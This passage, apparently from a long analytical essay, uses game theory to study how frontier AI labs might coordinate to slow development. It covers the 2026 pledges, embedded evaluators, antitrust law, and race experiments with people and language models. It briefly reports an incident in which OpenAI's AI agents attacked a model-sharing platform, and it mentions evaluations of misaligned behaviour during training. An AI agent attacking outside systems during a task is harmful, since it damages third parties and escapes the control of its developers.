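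A public statement avoids the chain. If both labs watch the same announcement and each knows the other is watching, the fact that it was made becomes common knowledge at once. Private assurances, however many, leave each lab unsure how the other interpreted the last one. Even when the statement is public, lab B can still doubt that it is true.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, is a public message of this kind. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

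Since the statement, each lab knows that senior people at its rivals think they may need a way to slow down, and knows that its rivals know this too. But nobody promised to slow down. Each lab also learned from the statement that its rivals are under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that no individual actor was willing to stop unilaterally. A lab that believed this would become less confident that its rival would hold back.

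### Letting a coin decide

Labs can also coordinate by agreeing to act on a random event. Aumann introduced this idea, called *correlated equilibrium*, in *Subjectivity and Correlation in Randomized Strategies* (1974). A correlated equilibrium is a rule for recommending actions, perhaps at random, that each player wants to follow if it expects the others to.

In the chicken version of the running example, a mediator could toss a coin to decide which lab races. The loser knows that its rival will race, so it gets 16 by restraining and only 10 by racing. The winner gets 64 by racing and 50 by restraining. Both labs therefore follow the result, although nobody enforces it. Before the toss, each lab's expected payoff is 40, compared with 26.2 in the mixed equilibrium, because the labs never race at the same time. The probability of disaster falls from about 48% to 20%.

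A mediator who speaks to each lab privately can do slightly better. For example, it could recommend restraint to both labs three times in 17, and otherwise tell one lab, chosen at random, to race and the other to restrain. A lab told to restrain thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival was told the same, which is just low enough for it to obey. Each lab's expected payoff is then about 41.8, and the probability of disaster is about 16%. The recommendations must stay private because a lab that knew its rival was restraining would race.

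The coin also helps the labs choose a stopping rule. If they toss it to decide between rules A and B, the leader expects 55 and the follower 45, compared with about 40 and 34 in the mixed equilibrium. The coin cannot help in a prisoner's dilemma, because each lab would ignore any recommendation to show restraint. In the stag hunt it is unnecessary, because both labs prefer mutual restraint to any lottery that includes racing.

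### Paying to be believed

A promise is more convincing if making it falsely would leave a lab worse off. In the running example, suppose lab A can give up something worth 20 before the labs choose, and lab B sees it do so. If lab A then raced, it would get at most 40 − 20 = 20, whereas racing without the sacrifice would have given it at least 25. The sacrifice makes sense only if lab A intends to show restraint and expects lab B to do the same, which would leave lab A with 30.

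Any cost between 15 and 25 works. Below 15, a lab that meant to race would also pay, since being believed raises its payoff from 25 to 40. Above 25, nobody would pay. (The argument assumes that lab B sees the payment as part of a plan. If lab B thinks it was a blunder or a stunt, lab A loses 20 and still faces a racing rival.)

Such a *costly signal* fails in the prisoner's dilemma. When *d* is 0.2, persuading a rival to restrain is worth 24 to a lab that races and 10 to a lab that restrains, so an insincere lab would be willing to give up at least as much to send the signal as a sincere one.

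Labs can also make *conditional promises*, such as "we will restrain if you do". Hassabis's answer at Davos about a pause that everyone joined was of this kind. In the stag hunt, a lab that makes such a promise will want to keep it. But two labs can both make it and keep racing, because each is waiting for the other to start. A *verifiable commitment* goes further by letting outsiders check whether the lab is doing what it said.

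### The pledges of 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for developing dangerous systems, used to include a pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0 dropped the pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

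This replaced an unconditional promise with a conditional one. In the running example, a promise to hold back even against a racing rival is hard to believe, because keeping it means accepting a payoff of 10 instead of 25. The new version is more believable, but it does little for two closely matched labs, because a lab without a significant lead has not promised to pause. A promise conditional on the rival's restraint would better support an equilibrium in which both hold back.

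That September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing three steps: independent evaluators working inside each lab, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He committed Anthropic to the first step unilaterally but made no commitment on the other two, and he noted that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

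Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same day to match the evaluator commitment. Because a rival had already announced that step, neither company had to wait for the other to go first. Martin wrote in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within 24 hours. He thought the companies saw themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which each would slow down only with some assurance that the others wouldn't take advantage. In the terms used here, that situation is closer to a stag hunt.

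Later that month, six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) called the accord voluntary. It also reported that President Trump had praised the executives' "tremendous self-policing" and meant to leave companies to their own devices.

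All of these pledges were cheap talk in the strict sense when labs made them, since nobody would have fined a lab for breaking one. But they were public, so a lab that broke one would at least do so in front of its rivals, customers and staff. The pledges to let evaluators in were also unusually easy to check, because everyone could soon see whether any had arrived.

### Opening the labs to evaluators

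Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any pacing commitment, and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside staff in banks. The model of deployment delays showed that labs may be able to sustain pacing only if they find out about each other's hidden progress soon enough. Testing a finished model gives them too little information, too late. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, argued that such testing could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked a platform for sharing AI models in July 2026. The problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo added that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model.

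Anthropic began to carry out its commitment in October. On the 15th it announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. It also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

Accounts differed on how much the evaluators could publish. Amodei had written that they should be able to publish key findings without editorial control. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks, who said that as late as 5 October both labs were seeking strict control over publication to protect trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve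 reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it redacted confidential information but did not seek the right to approve whole reports.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The commitments are limited in time. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. METR's first assessment concerns misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

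Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards yet existed for this kind of evaluation, that assessors could ask to speak to more employees, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with them.

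Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the programme fell short of employee-level access. He also noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the passage. If other labs also present their programmes this way, the accord's weaker wording could become the standard they expect of each other, much as "Critical" may come to mean "release with restrictions".

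Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal publicly, and a rival would then at least know that something was missing.

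Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. CNBC reported that OpenAI had fired three people for violating its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this.

These programmes are real steps towards verifiable commitments, and the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI took them without being legally required to. But the programmes deal more with safety practices than with speed. OpenAI says its initial assessments focus on alignment and safeguards. Anthropic could read a good report and be persuaded that OpenAI is careful, but still not know how quickly it is moving, and pacing depends on both. Compute and training information would best reveal a lab's speed, but Anthropic says it can't share them publicly. An evaluator could read the data in private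 and publish only a conclusion, such as whether the lab had kept within an agreed limit, but the labs would first have to agree on that limit.

METR is now working at both companies, which could help. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme in which a developer pauses when its model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, and other developers are told and pause related work. In one version, a single auditor tests several developers' models. An auditor whom both labs trust could create common knowledge by announcing to everyone at once that a limit had been reached, and would act much like Aumann's mediator. However, Reuters reported that the labs were considering rules against evaluators working at two labs at once, to protect trade secrets. Such rules would make a common auditor much harder to arrange.

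### From evaluators to speed limits

In late November, both companies addressed the pace of AI development. On the 22nd, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers commit to common limits on training until researchers got better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He suggested basing the limits partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). do Rosario (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, reported that Altman endorsed the idea, but that Pachocki had not specified the first limit or when it might take effect.

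Pachocki also published OpenAI's figures. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) lists log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model, and reports that OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.68 and 0.70. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Because the disclosure helps competitors, it is more than cheap talk, although a lab that meant to race might accept that disadvantage as readily as one that meant to show restraint. The disclosure is useful mainly because it makes OpenAI's progress easier to see.

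Labs could easily single out a number such as 0.70, but it would be a poor stopping point if they measured it differently. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, which other labs don't have. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per piece. A simple comparison would make Anthropic look closer to the limit than it is. In his post, Pachocki acknowledges that letting a model reason step by step makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity. A lab could therefore keep racing while staying within the limit. The Vanguard USA found no sign that any other developer had agreed to it.

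Anthropic chose to act alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for legislation including embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves AI, and said that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. The Straits Times (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, and had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

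Of all the year's pledges, this delay comes closest to a costly signal, because the lab gives up six weeks of training that a racing lab would want. It is unclear whether that loss is large enough to convince a rival. A lab that had planned to wait anyway, perhaps because its chips were late or its last model had problems, would lose nothing by presenting the wait as restraint. The 14-day rule is harder to check from outside than a missed launch, so its value as a signal will depend on whether evaluators can confirm that Anthropic is following it.

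Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Only Anthropic can observe whether that condition is met, so even if the promise is sincere, a rival can't use it to predict what Anthropic will do.

### Antitrust law

Competing labs can't simply agree to slow down, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing and bare restrictions on output, as illegal *per se*, without weighing their benefits. They judge others under the *rule of reason*, which compares the benefits to competition with the harms. A court might see an agreement to slow AI development as a restriction on output. If the court considered it a bare restriction,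 a safety justification would be unlikely to save the agreement.

The wording of an agreement therefore affects its legal risk. Holland & Knight contrast a promise to slow development collectively with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each lab sets its own timetable. The second is legally safer, but it omits the collective slowdown that would move the labs from racing to restraint. Existing exemptions for joint research offer only partial protection.

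The law also discourages some of the messages that would be most useful in a stag hunt. A regulator could read a conditional promise such as "We will slow down if you do" as an invitation to collude. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, over remarks about future pricing on a public call with investors, even though its rival had not accepted the invitation. A lab runs less legal risk if it slows down on its own and lets its rival respond. Embedded evaluators fit this approach because, as Holland & Knight note, they require no coordination between competitors.

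Amodei's essay raised the possibility of government mediation or antitrust waivers. If a government set the limit itself, the labs would not need a private agreement. It could also mediate by telling both labs at once which stopping rule to use.

### The charge of forming a cartel

Critics suspect the safety argument is a pretext. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that pacing would help established companies because they can afford heavy regulation more easily than newcomers can. It also questions METR's independence, on the grounds that part of its funding came from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

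Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that Anthropic puts itself at a disadvantage if it adopts a costly rule alone. If it then persuades governments to impose the same rule on everyone, it raises its rivals' costs, which may benefit it overall. The article compares this to the economist Bruce Yandle's "Bootleggers and Baptists", in which preachers and smugglers both support a ban on alcohol for different reasons, and says that Anthropic plays both roles.

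The payoff table isn't enough to judge whether two labs should cooperate. If each prefers 50 to 25, they might be avoiding a disaster, or they might be companies that would earn more if both spent less on competing. In the second case customers would lose, and the table doesn't include their losses.

In the passage The American Conservative quotes, Amodei replies that the most effective form of pacing is regulation of all American frontier companies, including those unwilling to cooperate. According to Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei conceded in his second essay that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. This partly answers Karpf (2026), who asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should police itself at all when Amodei's own company was winning the race. It does not answer Il Foglio,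 which complains precisely that Anthropic wants the state to extend the rule to its rivals.

How much an agreement resembles a cartel depends largely on what it restricts. A halt, like rule A, would protect Anthropic's lead. A ceiling on capability, like rule B, would favour its rivals, which a cartel's leading member would not normally want. Audit and reporting requirements could still burden small companies more, unless they applied only to frontier labs. An agreement that left prices alone, exempted companies well behind the frontier and let an outside body set the limit would be much harder to mistake for a cartel.

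## What people and language models do in two-lab race experiments

Researchers can vary the level of danger in a race game that people play for money and see whether the players choose differently, which they can't do with real labs. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han did this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026. A follow-up that August, *Humans Are More Diverse*, put language models in the same game.

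### The model behind the experiment

The game grew out of a model in *To regulate or not*, which Han wrote with three colleagues. In the model, a population of developers compete in pairs, and each tends to copy others who earn more. A developer that skips precautions works *s* times as fast as a careful one, but has a probability *p* of losing everything. If both work at the same speed, they share the prize.

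Suppose the prize is worth 1 and is much larger than anything else the developers earn. Over the time a careful developer needs to finish, two careful developers get 1/2 each, and two careless ones get *s*(1 − *p*)/2 each. If only one is careless, it gets *s*(1 − *p*) and the other gets nothing. When *s* is 1.5, these payoffs produce games from earlier sections.

| Probability of a setback | Game | Behaviour that spreads by imitation |
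|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Deadlock | Careless |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | Prisoner's dilemma | Careless |
| 0.67 to 0.78 | Stag hunt, carelessness risk-dominant | Careless |
| Above 0.78 | Stag hunt, care risk-dominant | Careful |

The paper treats the two middle rows as one "dilemma zone", where developers would earn more if all were careful but imitation makes them careless. It recommends regulation only in that zone, based solely on the developers' own earnings and without considering harm to anyone else.

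*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) found that carelessness spreads less when a few developers have many more rivals than the rest. But like the earlier models of trial and error in a population, this model doesn't directly predict what a single pair of labs would do.

### The race

In the experiment, each participant ran a company in a technological race against one other person. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved their company forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choice, progress, earnings and accumulated risk. After the fifth round and each later one, the race had a 20% chance of ending, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

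The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, or each won 50 if they tied. In each round, the companies also earned the small amounts given earlier, from 0.6 points for a lone Safe player to 2.4 for a lone Unsafe one.

A winner that had chosen Unsafe could lose everything it had earned in the race. The probability of this setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner that had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds faced a 20% risk. A company that finished behind faced no setback and kept its small earnings from the rounds.

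Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. Of these, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338. Most of those who didn't finish ran out of time, and 27 failed a test on the rules. Everyone who finished got £2 plus a bonus of up to £5, paid at £2 per 100 points.

### Two failed predictions

The researchers preregistered two main predictions before collecting the data. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people who were more willing to take risks, as measured by which of six gambles they chose, to choose Unsafe more often.

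The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, people chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time when the maximum risk was 60% and 56.4% of the time when it was 90%. A sample of this size rules out a large difference, but not one of about six percentage points in either direction. People's choices among the gambles were almost unrelated to their choices in the race.

After seeing how people behaved, the researchers added the group with a maximum risk of 10%. It chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, which differed significantly from each of the other groups in simple comparisons. One figure caption in the paper reverses the direction of this result. But the new group played later, and about 69% of its members were from South Africa, compared with 23% in the group with a 60% maximum risk and 43% in the 90% group. In regressions that control for nationality and other factors, the differences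 between the groups are not significant.

### Following the rival

The paper's best-known findings come from analyses that the researchers had not preregistered. They chose these analyses after their original predictions failed, and label them exploratory. Some of the findings may therefore be due to chance and need to be tested on new data.

The table gives results from their fullest regression, which covers 2,888 decisions. A positive coefficient means that Unsafe became more likely.

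| Predictor of choosing Unsafe | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Rival chose Unsafe in the last round | 0.607 | 0.002 |
| Each step of lead, if both last chose Safe | −0.296 | 0.048 |
| Change in the effect of a lead if the player last chose Unsafe | 0.466 | 0.011 |
| Player chose Unsafe in the first round | 0.217 | Between 0.05 and 0.1 |

The first coefficient means that a 50% chance of switching from Safe to Unsafe would rise to about 65% if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

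The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players chose Safe, those who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe. But after a player chose Unsafe against a Safe rival, being *ahead* went with slightly more Unsafe play (the two coefficients on the lead add up to 0.17). If the regression leaves out the first-round choice, the p-value for the lead rises from 0.048 to 0.113. In a simpler version with one coefficient for the lead in all situations, that coefficient is positive. Leads are also hard to interpret because players mostly get ahead by choosing Unsafe.

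The finding that people follow their rivals is more robust. It appears in every version of this regression that includes the rival's last choice, and it agrees with many repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments, in which people often copy their partner's last move. But the coefficient falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057) in the type of model the researchers preregistered, which gives each pair its own baseline. Some of the apparent copying may therefore arise because some pairs played Unsafe more than others throughout. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against interpreting the coefficients as the causal effect of one round on the next.

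### Where the equilibria lie

Suppose that each player must choose between two strategies for the whole race, always Safe and always Unsafe. Let *p* be the maximum risk. Over nine rounds,

- two Safe players expect 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 each
- a lone Safe player expects 9 × 0.6 = 5.4
- a lone Unsafe player expects (1 − *p*)(100 + 9 × 2.4) = 121.6(1 − *p*)
- two Unsafe players expect (1 − *p*)(50 + 9 × 2) = 68(1 − *p*) each.

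Mutual Safe play is an equilibrium if 59 is at least 121.6(1 − *p*), which requires *p* to be about 0.515 or more. Mutual Unsafe play is an equilibrium if 68(1 − *p*) is at least 5.4, which requires *p* to be about 0.921 or less. Between these values, both are equilibria.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Lone Unsafe | Lone Safe | Both Unsafe | Pure equilibria | Belief threshold for Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
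| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 | Both Unsafe | None |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 | Both Safe; both Unsafe | 68% |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 | Both Safe; both Unsafe | 3% |

The groups with maximum risks of 60% and 90% were therefore both playing a stag hunt, but that explains very little about why they behaved alike. The belief threshold is 68% with a maximum risk of 60%, which makes Unsafe risk-dominant, and only 3% with a maximum of 90%, which makes Safe risk-dominant. In the stag hunts that Dal Bó and colleagues studied, people cooperated more when the threshold was lower, so the 90% group should have chosen Safe noticeably more often.

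The real players could also change their action from round to round, so it is no longer an equilibrium for both to always choose Safe. Against a rival that always chooses Safe, a player can win by half a step by choosing Unsafe once and Safe in every later round. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, choosing Unsafe once carries only a 10% chance of a setback. The player expects 0.9 × 110.4 = 99.4 points, far more than 59.

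Flexible strategies can undermine mutual Unsafe play too. Against a rival that always chooses Unsafe, a player can choose Safe once and Unsafe afterwards. The player finishes half a step behind, so it never faces a setback and keeps about 16.6 points from the rounds. Matching the rival throughout earns 6.8 points when the maximum risk is 90% and 27.2 when it is 60%, so choosing Safe once is better at 90% but worse at 60%.

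Fernández Domingos and Han worked out the equilibria when players can also use either of two copying strategies, one that opens with Safe and one that opens with Unsafe. With a maximum risk of 10% or 60%, in every equilibrium both players open with Unsafe and keep choosing it. With 90%, the only equilibrium is for both players to open with Safe and copy each other, so neither ever chooses Unsafe. This fuller analysis predicts opposite behaviour in two groups that behaved the same.

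The paper reports that an evolutionary model with these four strategies reproduces the pattern. But when imitation is strong, the model predicts Unsafe play 98.0% of the time at a maximum risk of 60% and 1.9% of the time at 90%. It fits the data best when imitation is so weak that a developer copies a strategy earning 20 points more only about 55% of the time. A model with that much randomness would predict middling rates of Unsafe play for almost any set of strategies.

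A simpler explanation is that people didn't do these calculations. The reward for choosing Unsafe appeared on the screen after every round, while any setback came only at the end. The experiment wasn't designed to test this explanation.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Fernández Domingos, Han and a larger team had seven models play the two-player race, each against itself. The prompt gave each model the current round, the maximum risk, both companies' progress and the previous choices.

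| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash and Flash-Lite models | 73% to 83% |

The models played differently from one another, which the averages don't show. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. GPT-5-nano rarely chose Unsafe at any level of risk. The Gemini models chose it less often as the risk rose. The researchers had expected people to do the same, but they didn't.

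GPT-5.4-nano's average was closest to the human average, but it responded little to its rival's last move, which was the best predictor of what people did. People also varied much more than any one model. The researchers grouped similar sequences of play into eleven types, all of which occurred among the human players. Claude Opus 5's sequences all fell into two of these types, both of which began with mutual Safe play.

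The models were very sensitive to their instructions. The researchers told some of them to act as executives with one of six attitudes to risk. Changing the attitude from the most cautious to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A model's rate in the table therefore measures its response to one prompt and may be weak evidence of any lasting attitude to safety.

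It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The team gave a detailed comprehension test to a different, much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Such a model can produce a sensible-looking sequence of moves without weighing the risks. The seven models in the table may have understood the game better, but the paper doesn't show it.

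Two small OpenAI models also played races with three, four and five companies. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily as companies were added. The payoffs and the prompt also changed with the number of companies, so these races can't isolate the effect of a third or fourth company.

Results from other games differ again. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) found that language models tended to cooperate and did not settle into Nash equilibria when the prompt covered several rounds and the game was not zero-sum, though this depended on the prompt and the model. Such experiments would be directly relevant if companies let models make competitive decisions for them, but they are poor evidence of what human executives would do.

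### From paid pairs to companies

The stakes in the experiment were also much smaller than those real labs face. Winning was worth £2, and choosing Unsafe against a Safe rival earned about 3p more in that round than choosing Safe. People may think harder when billions of dollars or many lives are at stake, or they may be more reckless because the prize is so large.

The game would also change if the companies shared the danger. In the experiment, a company's Unsafe choices could ruin only that company. If instead a setback could ruin both companies with probability *p* whenever either always chose Unsafe, a lone Safe player would expect 5.4(1 − *p*), compared with 68(1 − *p*) from also choosing Unsafe. Mutual Unsafe play would then be an equilibrium at any maximum risk below 100%, as in the running example, and neither company could escape the danger by finishing half a step behind. At a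 maximum risk of 90%, the belief threshold would rise from 3% to 12%. It rises no further because a company that loses this race has little left to lose in a disaster, unlike a real lab.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models labs that share the danger, so each bears only part of the risk its own speed adds. In an illustrative calibration, three racing labs pass through a period of rapid AI progress in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. An experiment in which each lab bears all the risk it creates leaves out this reason to race, so it may understate the temptation to race.

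The players were anonymous individuals who had two minutes for each decision and no way to talk, whereas labs are organisations whose leaders know one another. The wording of the instructions could also have affected the results. The word "unsafe" could have discouraged players from making unsafe choices, while telling them that they were competing for "technological supremacy" could have encouraged those choices. There was no neutrally worded version, so we can't tell which mattered more.

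The researchers conclude that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure. Their experiment can't establish this, because every participant had a rival and the prize never changed. Testing it would require some participants to develop the technology alone or compete for a smaller prize.

Even so, experiments like this are useful because the researchers set the payoffs, so anyone can calculate the equilibria and compare them with what people did. Nobody knows OpenAI's or Anthropic's payoffs well enough to do that for real labs. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on a richer exercise, Intelligence Rising, a strategy game in which participants explore possible futures of AI. But the paper's lessons come from the judgement of three senior facilitators, and the game also aims to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so it can't replace a controlled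 comparison.

In the controlled version, with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always chose Safe would expect 59 points each, and two who always chose Unsafe would expect 6.8. People who had passed a test on the rules still chose Unsafe more than half the time, which the theory had not predicted. Executives have more time and better advice, but a model that assumes they will hold back once racing becomes dangerous enough to themselves still requires some evidence that they would.

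## What equilibrium analysis leaves out

People in the race experiments often did not play the equilibria that theory predicted, so we need to know when to expect two labs to reach one. That depends largely on what each lab believes about the other. Such beliefs are the subject of epistemic game theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) describes as the study of how players' beliefs and rationality influence their choices.

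Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) start *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* with a simple case. If each lab is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the other will do, their choices form a Nash equilibrium, because each choice is a best response to the other. Neither lab needs to know the other's payoffs or believe that the other is rational.

When two labs choose simultaneously, each has only a *conjecture* about the other's choice, meaning a probability for each action the other might take. The paper's main result for two players is that these conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if each lab knows both labs' payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows the other's conjecture. To "know" something here means to give it a probability of 100%.

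To see why, take the running example with *d* at 0.5, and suppose lab A thinks there is an 80% chance that lab B will restrain. Lab A's best response is to restrain. Lab B knows lab A's conjecture, payoffs and rationality, so it is certain that lab A will restrain, and its best response is to restrain too. Lab A can work this out from what it knows about lab B, so it should be certain that lab B will restrain. The conditions therefore rule out the 80% conjecture. Only three pairs of conjectures meet the conditions: each lab is certain the other will restrain, each is certain the other will race, or each is exactly 60% confident the other will restrain. These are the three equilibria found earlier, and the theorem doesn't select among them.

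With two players, one layer of knowledge is enough for equilibrium, although many game theorists, including Aumann himself, had written as if it required common knowledge. But knowing a rival's conjecture is still a demanding requirement. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a car buyer who knows the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain. Labs have no such statistics, because there are few labs and each generation of AI presents a somewhat new decision. A lab may know that its rival is wary of it, but not whether the rival thinks the lab is 55% or 65% likely to show restraint. In the running example, those two figures lead to opposite choices.

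The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Labs could also end up in an equilibrium by accident, without knowing much about each other.

### Two rational labs can miss each other

Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently asked what players would do if they did not know each other's conjectures. They assumed only that the payoffs and both players' rationality are common knowledge. A strategy is *rationalizable* if it is a best response to some belief about what the rival will do, the rival's choice is a best response to some belief the rival might hold, and so on without end.

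When *d* is 0.2, racing is the only rationalizable strategy, because no belief about the rival makes restraint a best response. When *d* is 0.5, both actions are rationalizable. Lab A can restrain because it thinks lab B expects it to restrain and will therefore do the same. Lab B can race because it thinks lab A expects it to race and will therefore do the same. Lab A then gets 10 and lab B gets 40. Lab A was wrong about lab B, but nothing it knew contradicted its belief, and neither lab reasoned badly.

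If all we know is that the labs are rational and understand the game, a stag hunt could therefore end in any of its four cells, not just the two that are pure equilibria.

Bernheim argues that a game played once contains no process that moves players towards equilibrium, since each choice is final when the player makes it. The labs therefore could not adjust after noticing the mismatch. If they know that they will meet again, they are playing a larger game, in which they choose plans for the whole series. That game may have many equilibria of its own, as the repeated prisoner's dilemma did. *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash*, an online essay, describes evolution as the other main reason theorists have given for expecting equilibrium. But evolutionary models describe large populations, so two labs have to rely mostly on reasoning about each other.

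Players can do better by missing an equilibrium than by reaching one. In one of Bernheim's examples, each player gets 3 in the only equilibrium, but would expect 3.5 if both used other strategies to try to outguess each other and were equally likely to succeed. Similarly, if the labs in the running example each tossed a coin to decide whether to race, each would expect a payoff of 31.25, compared with 25 if both raced.

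### When labs disagree about the danger

The payoff table uses one value of *d* for both labs. As shown earlier, if one lab puts *d* at 0.2 and the other at 0.5, and each knows the other's view, both race.

The published estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe that Gan collects vary by more than this. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gives 75% for a period of rapid progress with almost no safety effort. The forecasting group Samotsvety gives 25% for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10%. These figures measure different things, and none is a lab's official view. But if they were used as values of *d* in the running example, 75% would make the game a stag hunt and the others would make it a prisoner's dilemma.

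Disagreement about *d* causes trouble when the two labs' estimates fall on opposite sides of the 0.375 boundary, but it does no harm in itself. If one lab estimates 0.45 and the other 0.7, they are almost as far apart as 0.2 and 0.5, but both labs can restrain because their estimates are above 0.375. The first lab needs to be 73% confident that its rival will restrain, and the second only 26%.

Two labs that agree about *d* can still end up racing if each thinks the other might disagree. Suppose both put *d* at 0.5, but each thinks there is a 45% chance that the other puts it at 0.2. Each can then be at most 55% confident that its rival will restrain, which is less than the 60% it needs, so both race. Publishing their real estimates might prevent this.

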